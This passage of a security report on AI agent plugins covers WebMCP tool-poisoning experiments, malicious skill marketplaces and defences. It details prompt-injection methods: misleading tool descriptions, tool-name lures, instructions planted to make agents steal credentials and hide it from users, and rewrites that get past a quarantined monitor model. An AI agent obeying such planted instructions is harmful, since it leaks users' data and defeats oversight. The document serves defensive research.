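| Replaced an honest tool during the task | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Added a tool with a misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Added a misleading description and a read-only hint | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |
| Added a tool with an overlong description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
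| Added a tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

Replacing a tool nearly always worked, but this is weak evidence about the models' judgement. The agent needed a tool with a certain name, found one and called it, so it had almost nothing to judge. A more careful model would probably have done the same.

These attacks depended on timing. A script that runs before the page's own code can claim a tool's name first, and a swap works if it happens after the agent plans a step but before it makes the call. An agent that checked every tool at the start of the task would miss the swap. WebMCP's protection against swapped tools might not help an agent that fetches a fresh list at every step, because it could pick up the new tool under the old name. The tests used a script that imitates WebMCP, with the agent running outside the browser, so the rates in Chrome itself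 may differ.

Fewer than a fifth of the tasks were finished, so a user would often have noticed that a tool had been replaced. The researchers attribute the low completion rate to their hostile tools, which didn't return convincing results. An attacker who knew what the honest tool normally returns could imitate its output, and the agent would carry on.

The misleading description is harder to notice. Agents finished 81% of their tasks under this attack, the same share as when the added tool was neutral and no agent called it. In the coupon search, the agent would find a code, apply it and buy the right boots at the right price, but it would also send the advertiser the contents of the basket and the delivery address. The researchers didn't test whether people can spot such an attack, but the result of the task would give users little reason to look for one.

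### Which words persuade the models

In tests, agents called tools whose descriptions had official-looking labels only 17% of the time, and Claude never did. One such description presented the tool as a requirement of the payment card industry's security rules. The descriptions that worked better read like ordinary documentation. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases would therefore mostly catch the attacks that models already resist.

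The researchers also varied single fields of the description in one scenario, where the hostile tool was named "audit_logger". When the description told the agents always to call the tool before sending an email, they did so 93% of the time on average. With the read-only hint but without that instruction, the average was 87%. With suggestive text in the input format, it was 33%, and only Gemini called the tool. With both the instruction and the hint, every model called the tool every time.

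The 87% figure for the hint probably overstates its general effect. The comparison tool, which no agent called, also had a blander name, so the name may explain part of the difference. In a broader test across all four scenarios, with the hint as the main inducement, agents called the hostile tool only 6% of the time. The 87% figure is still worrying, because MCP's rule against trusting hints from unknown sources doesn't help much if the model sees the hint and becomes more likely to call the tool.

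Claude always obeyed the instruction in the plugin's description when that was the only lure, but never did when the input format also contained suggestive text. Perhaps the extra text made the attack easier for it to detect. A developer who had tested only the version with both would have concluded that Claude was immune.

Better models may solve part of this. The misleading description worked 74% of the time on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59% of the time on the three newer ones. The improvement came from Claude, whose rate fell from 75% to 38%, while the rate for OpenAI's model rose from 72% to 78%. All three companies have released newer models since June, which may well be fooled less often by misleading descriptions. But replacing a tool worked almost as well on the newer models as on the older ones, as one would expect if the models can't detect the difference.

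### What scanners find in skill marketplaces

A scanner has an easier job than an agent in some respects, because it can read a whole skill folder before anyone installs it and doesn't have to complete a purchase at the same time.

Ordinary antivirus programs look for harmful code, which a harmful skill may not contain. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" from ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw. The skill's folder had almost no code, and none of the antivirus engines that VirusTotal runs flagged it. But its instructions told users to download and run a program from elsewhere that was malware. VirusTotal caught the skill with a language model that reads all the files and summarises what the skill would actually do.

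By early February, VirusTotal had analysed just over 3,000 OpenClaw skills this way and found malicious traits in hundreds of them. One account had published 314 harmful skills, and a client that blocked that account would have avoided them all without inspecting any.

In the largest survey, the security company ESET (2026) analysed about 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May, and found 25,000 suspicious skills and more than 3,000 malicious ones. It had counted only about 600 malicious skills at the start of the period, and Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports this as a significant rise. But ESET had scanned only 60,000 skills by then, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%, and the suspicious share from about 17% to under 3%.

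Other surveys give very different shares. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a report from the security company Snyk, found 76 confirmed malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, or about 1.9%. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, studied 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub at the end of May. It also cites an audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%.

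| Survey | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Broader warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | – |
| Snyk's report | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | 13.4% had a critical security issue |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | 37.8% suspicious |
| ESET | About 900,000 | Over 3,000 | 0.3% | 2.8% suspicious |

The smaller surveys found higher shares, and a few busy publishers could explain much of that, as the account with 314 skills suggests. The two large surveys agree on how many skills are malicious but differ more than tenfold on how many are suspicious. A marketplace that blocked every suspicious skill could lose 3% of its catalogue or more than a third, depending on which survey's definition it used.

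"Suspicious" is hard to define because honest and hostile skills do many of the same things. Of the skills ESET selected for closer analysis, 84% ran commands without the user starting them, 31% downloaded other tools, and 31% used obfuscation or other opaque techniques. But an honest skill may also need to download a tool. ESET also discusses Credit Claw, a skill that lets an agent buy things through Amazon and Shopify. It does what it promises, but a later update could redirect the goods to somebody else. A scanner can detect that such a skill handles money but can't determine whether its publisher will later release a hostile update.

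Calling a skill "malicious" sometimes involves a guess about the future. ESET blocked one skill that used the customer's key for Google's Gemini service to evaluate videos. ESET objected that the skill's authors could change the instructions and send themselves the key.

### Missed skills and false alarms

None of these surveys can count the hostile skills that every scanner missed, but the disagreement between scanners gives some idea of the problem. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal with a static scanner, which looks for dangerous patterns in code and text, and with NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which examines what a skill's instructions would have an agent do. All three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, or 0.69% of the total. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one.

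The scanners checked for different things. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that ClawHub rated suspicious but only 14 of the 206 that it rated malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. A marketplace that used either scanner alone would have missed at least 56 of them.

These figures depend on ClawHub's own ratings, which a language model produced after seeing the scanners' results. VirusTotal may have scored well on malicious skills partly because the model relied on VirusTotal's results. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to have people label some of the disputed skills. Until then, the comparison shows that the scanners disagree, but not which of them is right.

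Scanners also raise false alarms. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, describe running SkillSpector on the 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at Workloft, a small firm that runs AI agents. They used only its pattern matching, not the optional language model. It raised 276 serious warnings. They checked these by hand and found that none pointed to anything malicious, though seven accurately described risky settings. Many of the rest came from documentation and test files, and some from skills that quoted a typical attack to warn the agent about it. The scanner also blocked 9 of 10 hostile skills that the firm had written as a test.

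Nine out of ten sounds good, but hostile skills are rare. Take 100,000 skills of which 0.3% are malicious, as in the two large surveys. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, which would be a far better record than Workloft's:

- It catches 270 of the 300 malicious skills and misses 30.
- It also flags 4,985 of the 99,700 honest skills.
- The chance that a flagged skill is malicious is 270 ÷ (270 + 4,985), or about 5%.

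A marketplace with paid reviewers could have them examine those 5,255 skills, which is much less work than reading all 100,000. An agent in the middle of a purchase has no reviewer to ask. It can refuse every skill that has a warning, losing about 18 honest skills for every malicious one it avoids, or it can learn to ignore the warnings.

Attackers can also test their skills against the same scanners. In June, the security firm AIR got a harmless test skill past Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners, according to Constantin's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026). In October, VirusTotal reported on 35,878 skills submitted for analysis, and its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers one way publishers try to get past a check. Submitted skills are not a random sample of what agents install, so they are more useful for learning how attackers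 work than for estimating how common attacks are.

Jake Moore, an adviser at ESET, suggested a simpler test to Palmer, which is to look for tools that request sweeping access to files or credentials for a simple task. An agent could apply this test without guessing at the publisher's intentions, since a coupon tool that requests access to the mailbox fails whether its publisher is a thief or careless. The test wouldn't catch a tool that misuses the limited access it requests.

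### Chrome's advice to agent builders

Google's Chrome team (2026) warns developers whose agents use WebMCP about malicious manifests, which are tool definitions with instructions hidden in a name, description or parameter. It also warns about contaminated outputs, in which an honest tool returns someone else's text, such as a user's comment, that contains an instruction. The team accepts that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, so it recommends several layers of protection around the model.

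Some of these are fixed rules that ordinary code can enforce. The agent should reject any tool response over a set length, deal only with origins relevant to the task, and ask the user to confirm actions. It should assume that a tool changes something unless the tool's description or read-only hint clearly indicates otherwise.

Other layers rely on models. In "spotlighting", the agent marks untrusted text and tells the model to treat it as data. Wrapping the text in tags adds little length, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can end the marked section early. Encoding the text in Base64, which represents data as a string of plain characters, prevents this but makes the text about a third longer. Chrome also suggests classifiers that scan tool descriptions before any call and tool outputs after it. A second model, called a critic, can compare each planned call with the user's request,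 usually without seeing the text that may have misled the first model.

This is a reasonable answer to contaminated outputs. A product review shouldn't contain instructions for the agent, so the agent loses little by treating the whole review as data. Tool descriptions are harder because an agent has to follow them to some extent to use the tool. A shop may honestly state that the agent must create a basket before adding an item, and a hostile instruction such as "call this before sending an email" has the same form. Neither spotlighting nor a classifier can easily separate the two.

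The critic looks more promising against misleading descriptions. If the user asked for a coupon and the agent plans to send the delivery address to a logging tool, a critic that has never read the tool's description can reasonably reject the step. But it must also allow honest steps that the user never mentioned. Chrome's developers want the critic to allow personal data only when the tool strictly requires it to function, but the tool's author writes the list of required fields.

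The exception for read-only tools is a mistake, at least for unfamiliar origins, because a hostile tool with a false read-only hint could run without the user's confirmation. An agent could prevent this by following MCP's rule of accepting the hint only from trusted sources.

None of the advice deals directly with a replaced tool. The critic would be given the expected name and sensible arguments, and the limit on origins wouldn't help because the hostile script is part of the shop's own page. Chrome rightly tells developers to measure how vulnerable their own agents are, since the right mix of layers depends on the agent. But an agent could pass tests for hidden instructions and still call a hostile replacement with the same name as the real tool.

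The June experiment tested two defences that don't require the model to judge anything. The first, against replaced tools, tied each tool name to an origin and rejected later registrations of that name from a different origin. The second, against misleading descriptions, intercepted calls to third-party tools and restricted which fields those tools could receive. Data theft fell to zero in all five main attacks, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

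In most of these attempts the agent still called the hostile tool, so the models were no better at recognising it, but the call carried nothing worth stealing. Somebody would have to decide in advance that a coupon tool may receive a basket total but not an address, which seems manageable. The program that enforced the rules also had to be able to identify third-party tools. In the experiment it could, because the researchers simulated the tools' origins, but a real browser assigns the advertising script's tools to the shop.

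## Whether a verified origin says who wrote the plugin

The defences in the June experiment worked because *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an origin for each tool. In a real browser, the advertising script runs as part of shop.example, even though it comes from the advertiser's server. Sites depend on this because libraries from other servers need to change the page. But if the script registers a tool, the browser labels the tool "shop.example". It would give the same label to a tool from the shop's own code or from an analytics script, so the label correctly identifies the page's origin but not who wrote the tool.

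Frames are easier to handle. According to W3C, Hofmann worried at a March meeting that an advertiser could use a frame to register a tool described as "the real checkout tool". The browser would at least attribute that tool to the advertiser, so the shop's assistant could leave it out.

Proof of domain control has the same gap. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a proposal for vetting MCP servers, notes that "a valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate". In this case, the certificate even belongs to the honest shop.

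### How much of a page other companies write

In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) measured how often origin and authorship differ. He loaded the landing pages of 1,270 websites in September and recorded which script had created or changed each element, such as a link, a button or a text field. The browser's usual method attributed an average of 10% of a page's elements to third parties, compared with 22.7% using the recordings.

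Across all the pages, the usual method wrongly credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. It made the same mistake with 90.3% of the third-party elements that accept typed text and 92.2% of those that submit forms. On about two thirds of the pages, third-party scripts had also changed elements that the site had created.

These figures cover page elements, and the share for WebMCP tools could be quite different. But a script that can add a form to the shop's page can also register a tool there, so an agent has no reason to expect origin labels to be more accurate for tools.

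A hostile script in the page can already read the basket and the delivery address and press the buttons without a tool, so Iqbal leaves such scripts out of the threat model. That is a fair choice for attacks confined to one page, but the shopping agent can also reach the mailbox, which the script can't.

### A credential for each tool

WebMCP-Phalanx, a defence that researchers proposed in August 2026, tries to make up for the missing information in two layers. In the first, the browser issues a credential whenever a script registers a tool, and a script must present that credential to change or remove the tool. The credential is a capability, like the tokens in Hardy's solution to the compiler problem. The browser also labels each tool with its source and one of three trust levels, and the label lasts as long as the tool does.

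The second layer splits the agent into two models. The first, which is quarantined, reads tool descriptions, tool outputs and other text from the page, and checks for prompt injection. It can't call any tools, so an instruction that fools it has no direct effect. The second model can call tools, but it is supposed to receive only text that the first has cleared. Scripts in the page can't see the quarantined model's internal state.

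WebMCP's designers had considered something like the credential. They had already agreed that nobody should be able to remove a tool that someone else registered. In March, according to W3C, Farolino presented three ways to handle removal, one of which was to return a token when a tool is registered. He worried that no existing web interface worked that way, and the group chose to have scripts pass in the original tool definition instead.

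The credentials worked well against tampering. Attacks that overwrote or removed an honest tool succeeded in all 20 runs without the credentials and in none of 20 with them, because the browser layer returned an error whenever a script tried to alter a tool that wasn't its own. In a related test, the honest tool answered none of the agent's 20 calls without the defence and all 20 with it.

This would stop the advertising script from replacing the shop's coupon tool, but the script could still register a second tool beside it, and the browser would issue a valid credential for that one too.

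### Why a correct label can mislead

The researchers then tested hostile text in two places, the tool's description and the text that a tool returns. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the hostile tool and the attacker's server received the data. They ran each combination 80 times:

| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through returned text |
|---|---|---|
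| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Fixed rules that strip out text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Quarantined model that reads the text | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

Labels failed against hostile descriptions because every script in the page had the same origin, so a rule that rejects tools from foreign origins never applied. The hostile tool also carried a label that marked it as trusted, which gave the agent a false reason to use it. The researchers attribute the two extra successes to this. The labels clearly didn't help, but a difference of two in 80 could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that they made matters worse.

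Labels failed against returned text for another reason. The browser assigns a label when a script registers the tool, before the hostile text exists.

Stripping worked almost completely on returned text because a program can replace all of it with a placeholder. Stripping a description left the tool's name in place. The researchers then varied only the name, keeping the hostile text the same. No attack got through the stripping rules when the name was irrelevant or generic, but 25% did when it sounded like a common step in the task, and 70% did when it sounded like an essential one. The advertiser would therefore do better to call its tool "apply_coupon" than to write a persuasive description. The quarantined model stopped all of these attacks.

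Two attacks through returned text got past the quarantined model. In both, the agent called the hostile tool because of its name, before there was any returned text to inspect. The tool had a clean description and returned a harmless status message, so reading either would not have revealed the attack.

The defence seems to have reduced task completion only slightly. Agents protected by the quarantined model finished 56 of 80 tasks during the description attacks, against 61 of 80 with no attack, a difference small enough to be chance. Undefended agents under attack finished 66, because the hostile tool's name in the checkout task fitted the task so well that it led the agent through more of the steps. Comparing the defence only with undefended agents under attack would therefore overstate the harm it did.

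### An attacker who knows the defence

The zero in the table is for fixed attacks. The researchers also simulated an attacker who had the quarantined model's instructions and could see whether each attempt had worked. This attacker got 15 of 16 hostile descriptions through, usually after a single rewrite.

The rewrites moved the lure from the description into the tool's name, and the agent called the tool before the quarantined model had finished its inspection. They didn't persuade that model that hostile text was harmless. The researchers suggest a gate that holds back every call until the quarantined model has checked all the text the agent can see. This would fix the timing, and it seems worth the delay. But a name like "apply_coupon" is harmless in itself, so the model may have no reason to flag it even if it reads it in time.

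The tests also relied on an emulation, in which a script imitated WebMCP and the new credentials in a real browser. That script had to load before the attacker's and save clean copies of the browser functions it needed. The researchers argue that a version built into the browser would be harder to attack, so their results are a cautious estimate. That is reasonable for the credentials, but not for the identity of scripts, which the emulation had to assume because ordinary JavaScript can't establish it.

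Even a native version would have the usual weakness of capabilities, that anyone who holds one can use it. If the shop's code leaks its credential, or offers a function that removes tools on request, the advertising script can still get the coupon tool removed.

### Text that outlives its tool

WebMCP-Phalanx also covers tools that have been removed. In one test, a tool on the first page returned instructions for a bank transfer. The agent then moved to a second page, and the browser removed the tool. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 80% of runs. Removing the tool reduced this only to 70%, a difference of two runs in 20, because the instructions were still in the agent's conversation history.

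With removal alone, the agent also completed fewer tasks, 16 of 20 compared with 19 when the tool stayed. In the runs that failed, the agent treated a false claim about an audit as true, stopped, and asked the user to confirm a transfer that the attacker had invented, which a user who trusts the agent might well approve.

To fix this, the researchers label the text as well as the tool. When the browser removes a tool, the labels on everything the tool returned become invalid, and the agent stops treating that text as trusted. Attacks then succeeded in 0% of runs, and the agent completed every task. The rest of the defence was also running in this test, so the label rule may not be the only reason for these results.

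The rule could be inconvenient in the coupon search. If the agent finds a code on the coupon partner's page and then goes to the shop to pay, the tool that supplied the code no longer exists. The client would need to keep the code as plain data and discard any advice that came with it.

### Script identity and a trust list from the site

The researchers propose two changes to WebMCP for the problem their credentials can't solve. Neither was part of their tests.

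One option is for the browser to identify the script that registers each tool. A page can't do this reliably, because scripts that share an origin can falsify the usual evidence, such as the record of which function called which. The browser compiles every script before running it, so it could attach an identity that the script can't change. The advertiser's tool would then carry two labels, one for the shop's page and one for the advertiser's script.

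Iqbal's measurements give some idea of how this could work. Iqbal identified each script by the company's domain, the file's web address and a hash of its contents. Scripts can generate more code while they run, so Iqbal's program traced that code back to the script that produced it. The program treated any change whose source it couldn't identify as untrusted.

Iqbal's program ran as JavaScript inside the page and assumed that other scripts wouldn't interfere with it. For that reason, Iqbal also recommends moving the recording into the browser. Iqbal notes that another research team maintained similar changes through ten versions of Chrome without difficulty. Tools should be easier to cover than page elements, because a script can create an element in many ways but has to register a tool through WebMCP.

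Domains are still an imperfect guide to companies. Iqbal's method classed travel-assets.com as a third party on the website of the travel company Vrbo, although Vrbo owns the domain. It is more dangerous to mistake a third party's script for the site's own, which will happen if the shop copies the advertiser's script to its own server.

A script may also deliver text that its author didn't write. In one of Iqbal's examples, insurers supply their quotes to a comparison page through their own scripts. One honest insurer's script passes on promotional text from brokers, and a broker adds a note asking AI assistants to open a different quote. Script identity would correctly lead to the insurer, who didn't write the note.

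The other proposed change is for the site to supply a trust list. A browser can detect that the shop loaded the advertiser's script, but not whether the shop trusts the advertiser to offer tools to agents. The shop would have to declare this, much as sites can already use a Content Security Policy to list where a page may load scripts from. If the shop listed only itself and its coupon partner, the browser could refuse the advertiser's tool before it reached any agent.

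Iqbal doubts that sites can be relied on for this kind of information. They have been slow to adopt even Content Security Policy, and the median site among the thousand most popular includes 66 third parties, some of which load others that the site's owner has never heard of. This is a strong objection to labelling everything on a page, but a list for tools could be much shorter. The shop would have to name only the few companies whose tools it wants, and a script from anyone else would get no tools by default.

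The trust list depends on script identity because the browser can't enforce a list of companies without knowing whose script is making the request. Even without the list, script identity would let a client treat the advertiser's tool as coming from ads.example, so the filter that already excludes unwanted frames would exclude the script too.

### Cloned skills on skills.sh

On marketplaces, too, the verified source may not be the author a user has in mind. In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a campaign on skills.sh, Vercel's public registry of skills. The attacker imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

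On 2 July, someone using the name Karli registered the domain getpaperclipp.com, with an extra "p", and created a GitHub organisation called "getpaperclipai". The real project's organisation is "paperclipai". Karli then copied the project's entire source code, including its skills. By 5 July, skills.sh was listing the copies, and one of them showed 2,264 installs.

Karli controlled that domain and that GitHub organisation, so a check of either would have succeeded. At that point the skills were also exact copies of legitimate work. If a user had asked who wrote them, a truthful answer would have been "Paperclip's developers", even though a thief was publishing them.

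The skills became harmful on 11 July, when Karli added a setup guide in seven places. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the guide only if Paperclip needed installing or starting. An agent following the guide would download a script without checking the server's certificate, then run it. The script searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets in up to 127 places on a Mac or Linux computer and sent what it found to Karli's server.

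The skills were also written as if they had the real project's authority. They described Karli's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip, warned agents away from the genuine package, and told them to treat skills.sh as the "source of truth" for skills. An agent that tried to verify the source by reading the plugin's own documentation would have become more confident in the fake.

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. This total adds up installs of several skills, many of which refer to one another, and Zenity Labs cautions that it isn't a count of people. The number of victims is unknown. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies may survive in other repositories and on users' machines.

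Karli had less success with ordinary software packages. Researchers spotted one on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, in under two hours, and a second within an hour. The second package's public source code was harmless, but the workflow that published it fetched a file Karli had uploaded by hand and sent that file to PyPI, using the short-lived identity tokens that trusted publishing relies on. A client that checked only the repository and workflow in the build record would have found the ones Karli intended, without learning that the published file came from elsewhere.

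Besides the skills in this campaign, Zenity found dozens of other harmful or dangerous ones, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that one of them removed Claude's built-in tool for creating skills and installed a copycat without telling the user. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that someone had apparently reserved for later. The Next Web points out that Zenity sells security for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the danger, but the removals by Vercel and GitHub support its account of the Paperclip skills.

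A marketplace could catch some clones by comparing new skills with existing ones and investigating when a different publisher offers the same files. It could also let a project list on its own website the accounts that publish its skills, similar to the trust list for scripts. Paperclip's real developers could then have listed "paperclipai", giving clients grounds to refuse "getpaperclipai".

Such a declaration wouldn't help when a stranger publishes from the right account. In November, AIR reported fake versions of popular coding skills that install password-stealing malware on Windows. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR found the malware in 487 public repositories. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware.

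The fake skills also included a genuine, signed updater from the text editor Notepad++. When the updater starts, it loads a library file from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious one. The signature was valid but covered only the updater, much as the shop's origin is correct for a page that runs an advertiser's script.

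## Whether an approval still holds when the plugin runs

A reviewer approves only what they saw that day, and a signature covers only the signed files. The agent may run the plugin weeks later, and by then the publisher may have changed the plugin's code, its tool description or a web page that its instructions refer to. If a shopper approved a coupon skill in March, the agent could be following quite different instructions in May, under the same name and from the same publisher.

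Approved lists are the most exposed to changes made after approval, because a marketplace may review a plugin once and thousands of agents then rely on that review. An agent that judges each offer during the task leaves less time for a change, but the plugin can still change between the agent's judgment and its action. Three cases from 2026 involved changes in different places: a linked page, the files of a pinned plugin, and the text that a remote server sent.

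### A page that changed after the review

AIR's test skill from June 2026 was meant to show that a skill could turn hostile without anyone editing it. It passed every scanner the firm tried. The skill, brand-landingpage, interviewed users about their brand and built a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR submitted it to a skill marketplace's GitHub repository, which had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars (users' marks of approval). The maintainers accepted it after a few days, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the skill then shared the repository's good reputation.

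AIR also promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement, then changed the page the skill linked to. Constantin reported that, according to AIR, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The payload collected only the user's e-mail address.

In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, the independent author Hoppe (2026) checked AIR's account against the traces on GitHub. The pull request (the proposal to add the skill), the review and the skill file were all there, and the file was still public on 23 September, three months after AIR had explained the trick. Hoppe found no malicious line in the file. It tells the agent to treat Stitch's online documentation as the "ground truth", to install the development kit if it is missing, and not to bother the user with the technicalities. The documentation link leads to a domain that contains Stitch's name but belongs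 to AIR.

Hoppe points out that an honest author would write the same instructions for a new product that changes often. The wrong address was the only problem a scanner could have found by reading the folder, and a scanner that followed the link before the change would presumably have found harmless documentation.

GitHub's records can't show how many agents opened the page, so AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000. AIR sells security products and benefits from alarm about skills. *Partnering with Air*, published by its investor Sequoia Capital, openly describes how AIR published a related experiment and released its own skill scanner on the same day. But the main point doesn't depend on AIR's figures, because anyone can read the skill file and see that it contains an instruction for agents to obey a page outside the repository.

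The related experiment, SkillJacking, suggests that an attacker may not need to write a skill. Sequoia Capital says that 925 skills already in use relied on dead links, whose addresses AIR registered. By AIR's count, about 134,000 agents had installed those skills. The people who wrote the skills may have been honest and simply let an address lapse.

Criminals have exploited similar weaknesses. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Manifold Security traced scam pages to domains that skill authors had used as dummy addresses in their examples. The redirects were cloaked, so only some visitors saw the scam.

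### A pinned version that the agents didn't verify

Pinning a plugin to the version that a marketplace reviewed protects the files inside the package only if the agent checks that the files it loads match that version. In September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that four coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version but never made this check, so whoever controlled a plugin's repository could supply different files.

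The agent would still report a clean installation of the approved version. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest, because the attacker needed to control only the plugin's own repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) mentions three ways to get that control: the author turns dishonest, somebody steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes hands. Trent's *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that was already installed without the victim doing anything.

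AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Their responses differed:

| Agent | Response | What the vendor made public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | A changelog entry about verifying plugin versions |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix when AIR published on 17 September | No changelog entry about such a check by 27 September |
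| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the program | A move of consumer users to its successor, Antigravity CLI |

Anthropic released a fix quickly but did not mention it in the release notes, so an administrator who read them to decide whether to update would not have known about it. GitHub's position was worse, because its documentation still said that later changes to a repository's branches could not affect a pinned installation. According to Digital Matters, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September.

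AIR has a commercial interest here too, and says that customers of two of its products were not affected. But the evidence is stronger than for the 26,000 agents, because OpenAI's changelog describes the check that AIR said was missing. AIR exaggerates when it calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". In May, AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026) had already summarised research by Orca Security in which skills passed a marketplace's audits and a later update made them malicious.

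The repair is to have the agent check which version of the plugin it fetched and stop if that isn't the pinned one. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes this as a one-line fix. The check has to be in the agent because the agent loads the files. AIR says a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain code-hosting services, but this would exclude services that the agents officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI.

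The check also helps only when a plugin is pinned. In August, Red Hat warned that Claude Code plugin updates had neither a fixed version nor a hash, so reinstalling a plugin fetched whatever was then in the repository's main branch. An attacker who controls an unpinned plugin's repository can therefore change the code users install without a flaw like Plugin4Shell.

### A server that turned hostile after three calls

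With a remote plugin, the client has few files to check. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), which the security company Pillar Security published on 12 August, describes an MCP server that turned hostile after three calls. The server, named productivity-suite, offered two tools, one to format text and one to summarise it.

The server counted each client's tool calls separately. After a client's third call, the server sent it new tool descriptions and prompts (ready-made instructions that an MCP server can offer). The new text instructed the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide this from the user. Pillar's researchers triggered the change by sending only harmless text, and confirmed that the server's public source code worked the same way.

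The attacker tried to spread the server through GitHub. On 10 August, one account sent 23 pull requests to unrelated projects within 74 minutes. When Pillar reviewed them, the projects had closed 19 and merged none. The report is therefore good evidence of a working attack and an attempt to distribute it, but not of any theft.

Seventeen of the pull requests added the server's address to a project's configuration. If a project had accepted one and pinned every file, all the hashes would still have matched after the third call, because the address in the configuration had not changed. Even a hash of the server's own program would have matched, because the hostile text was in the code from the beginning and the server held it back.

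A reviewer who tried each tool once would also have approved the server. Reading the source code would have exposed it, but a remote server might not run the code its operator published.

The client could still have noticed the change by pinning a hash of the tool descriptions, as Fogel recommends. The hash should also cover the prompts, because Pillar found hostile instructions there too.

This check works because the server had to change its text to mislead the agent. It would miss a server that turns hostile without changing its descriptions, which PolicyLayer, a reference page on MCP security, calls a "sleeper".

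### What each remedy would have stopped

A client or marketplace could respond to these cases in four ways:

| Remedy | AIR's skill | Plugin4Shell | Pillar's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the hash when loading the files | No | Yes | No |
| Forbid instructions from outside the package | Yes | No | Yes, if the package includes the tool descriptions |
| Ask for approval after every change | No | No, because the agent didn't detect the change | Yes, if the client compares descriptions and the user refuses |
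| Monitor the plugin and the agent | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Checking the hash is the easiest of these, because ordinary code can do it without asking the user anything. It would also have delayed a 2025 attack in which a counterfeit package called postmark-mcp won users before an update made it secretly copy their outgoing e-mail. A researcher quoted in Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) estimated that thousands of e-mails were stolen and said the malicious code was one line long. An enforced pin would have kept existing users on the harmless version until somebody approved the update, but that person would have had to notice the line to stop the attack.

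**Forbidding outside instructions** would have stopped AIR's skill, because the package would have had to include Stitch's setup guide, and agents would then have followed the reviewed version. According to Trent, OWASP, a group that publishes lists of common security risks, includes untrusted external instructions in its list for skills. But an included guide goes out of date, and the publisher has to release a new version of the skill whenever the product changes.

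The rule is also hard to enforce, since a model that reads a page may follow the page's instructions despite the rule. Ordinary code would have to enforce it, for instance by refusing to install software that the package doesn't list. A coupon skill needs outside pages to find coupon codes, but the client can keep only the codes.

For a remote server, the equivalent is to store the tool descriptions in the package and show the model only those, as Microsoft's older arrangement for Copilot agents did. This would have kept the hostile text from Pillar's server from reaching the model, but it would also have delayed legitimate changes.

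**Asking for fresh approval** works only for changes the client can detect. AIR's skill file never changed, and the agents affected by Plugin4Shell treated their version as the approved one. With Pillar's server, a user would probably have refused a text formatter that suddenly asked for login keys. A smaller change, such as a coupon tool that now requires an e-mail address, is much easier to approve without thinking.

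Fogel proposes a sensible compromise that would require new approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions, so correcting a spelling mistake in its description wouldn't interrupt a harmless task. Users also need to see what they are approving. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues* notes that users of the marketplace Orca studied could update all their skills at once without reviewing any of them.

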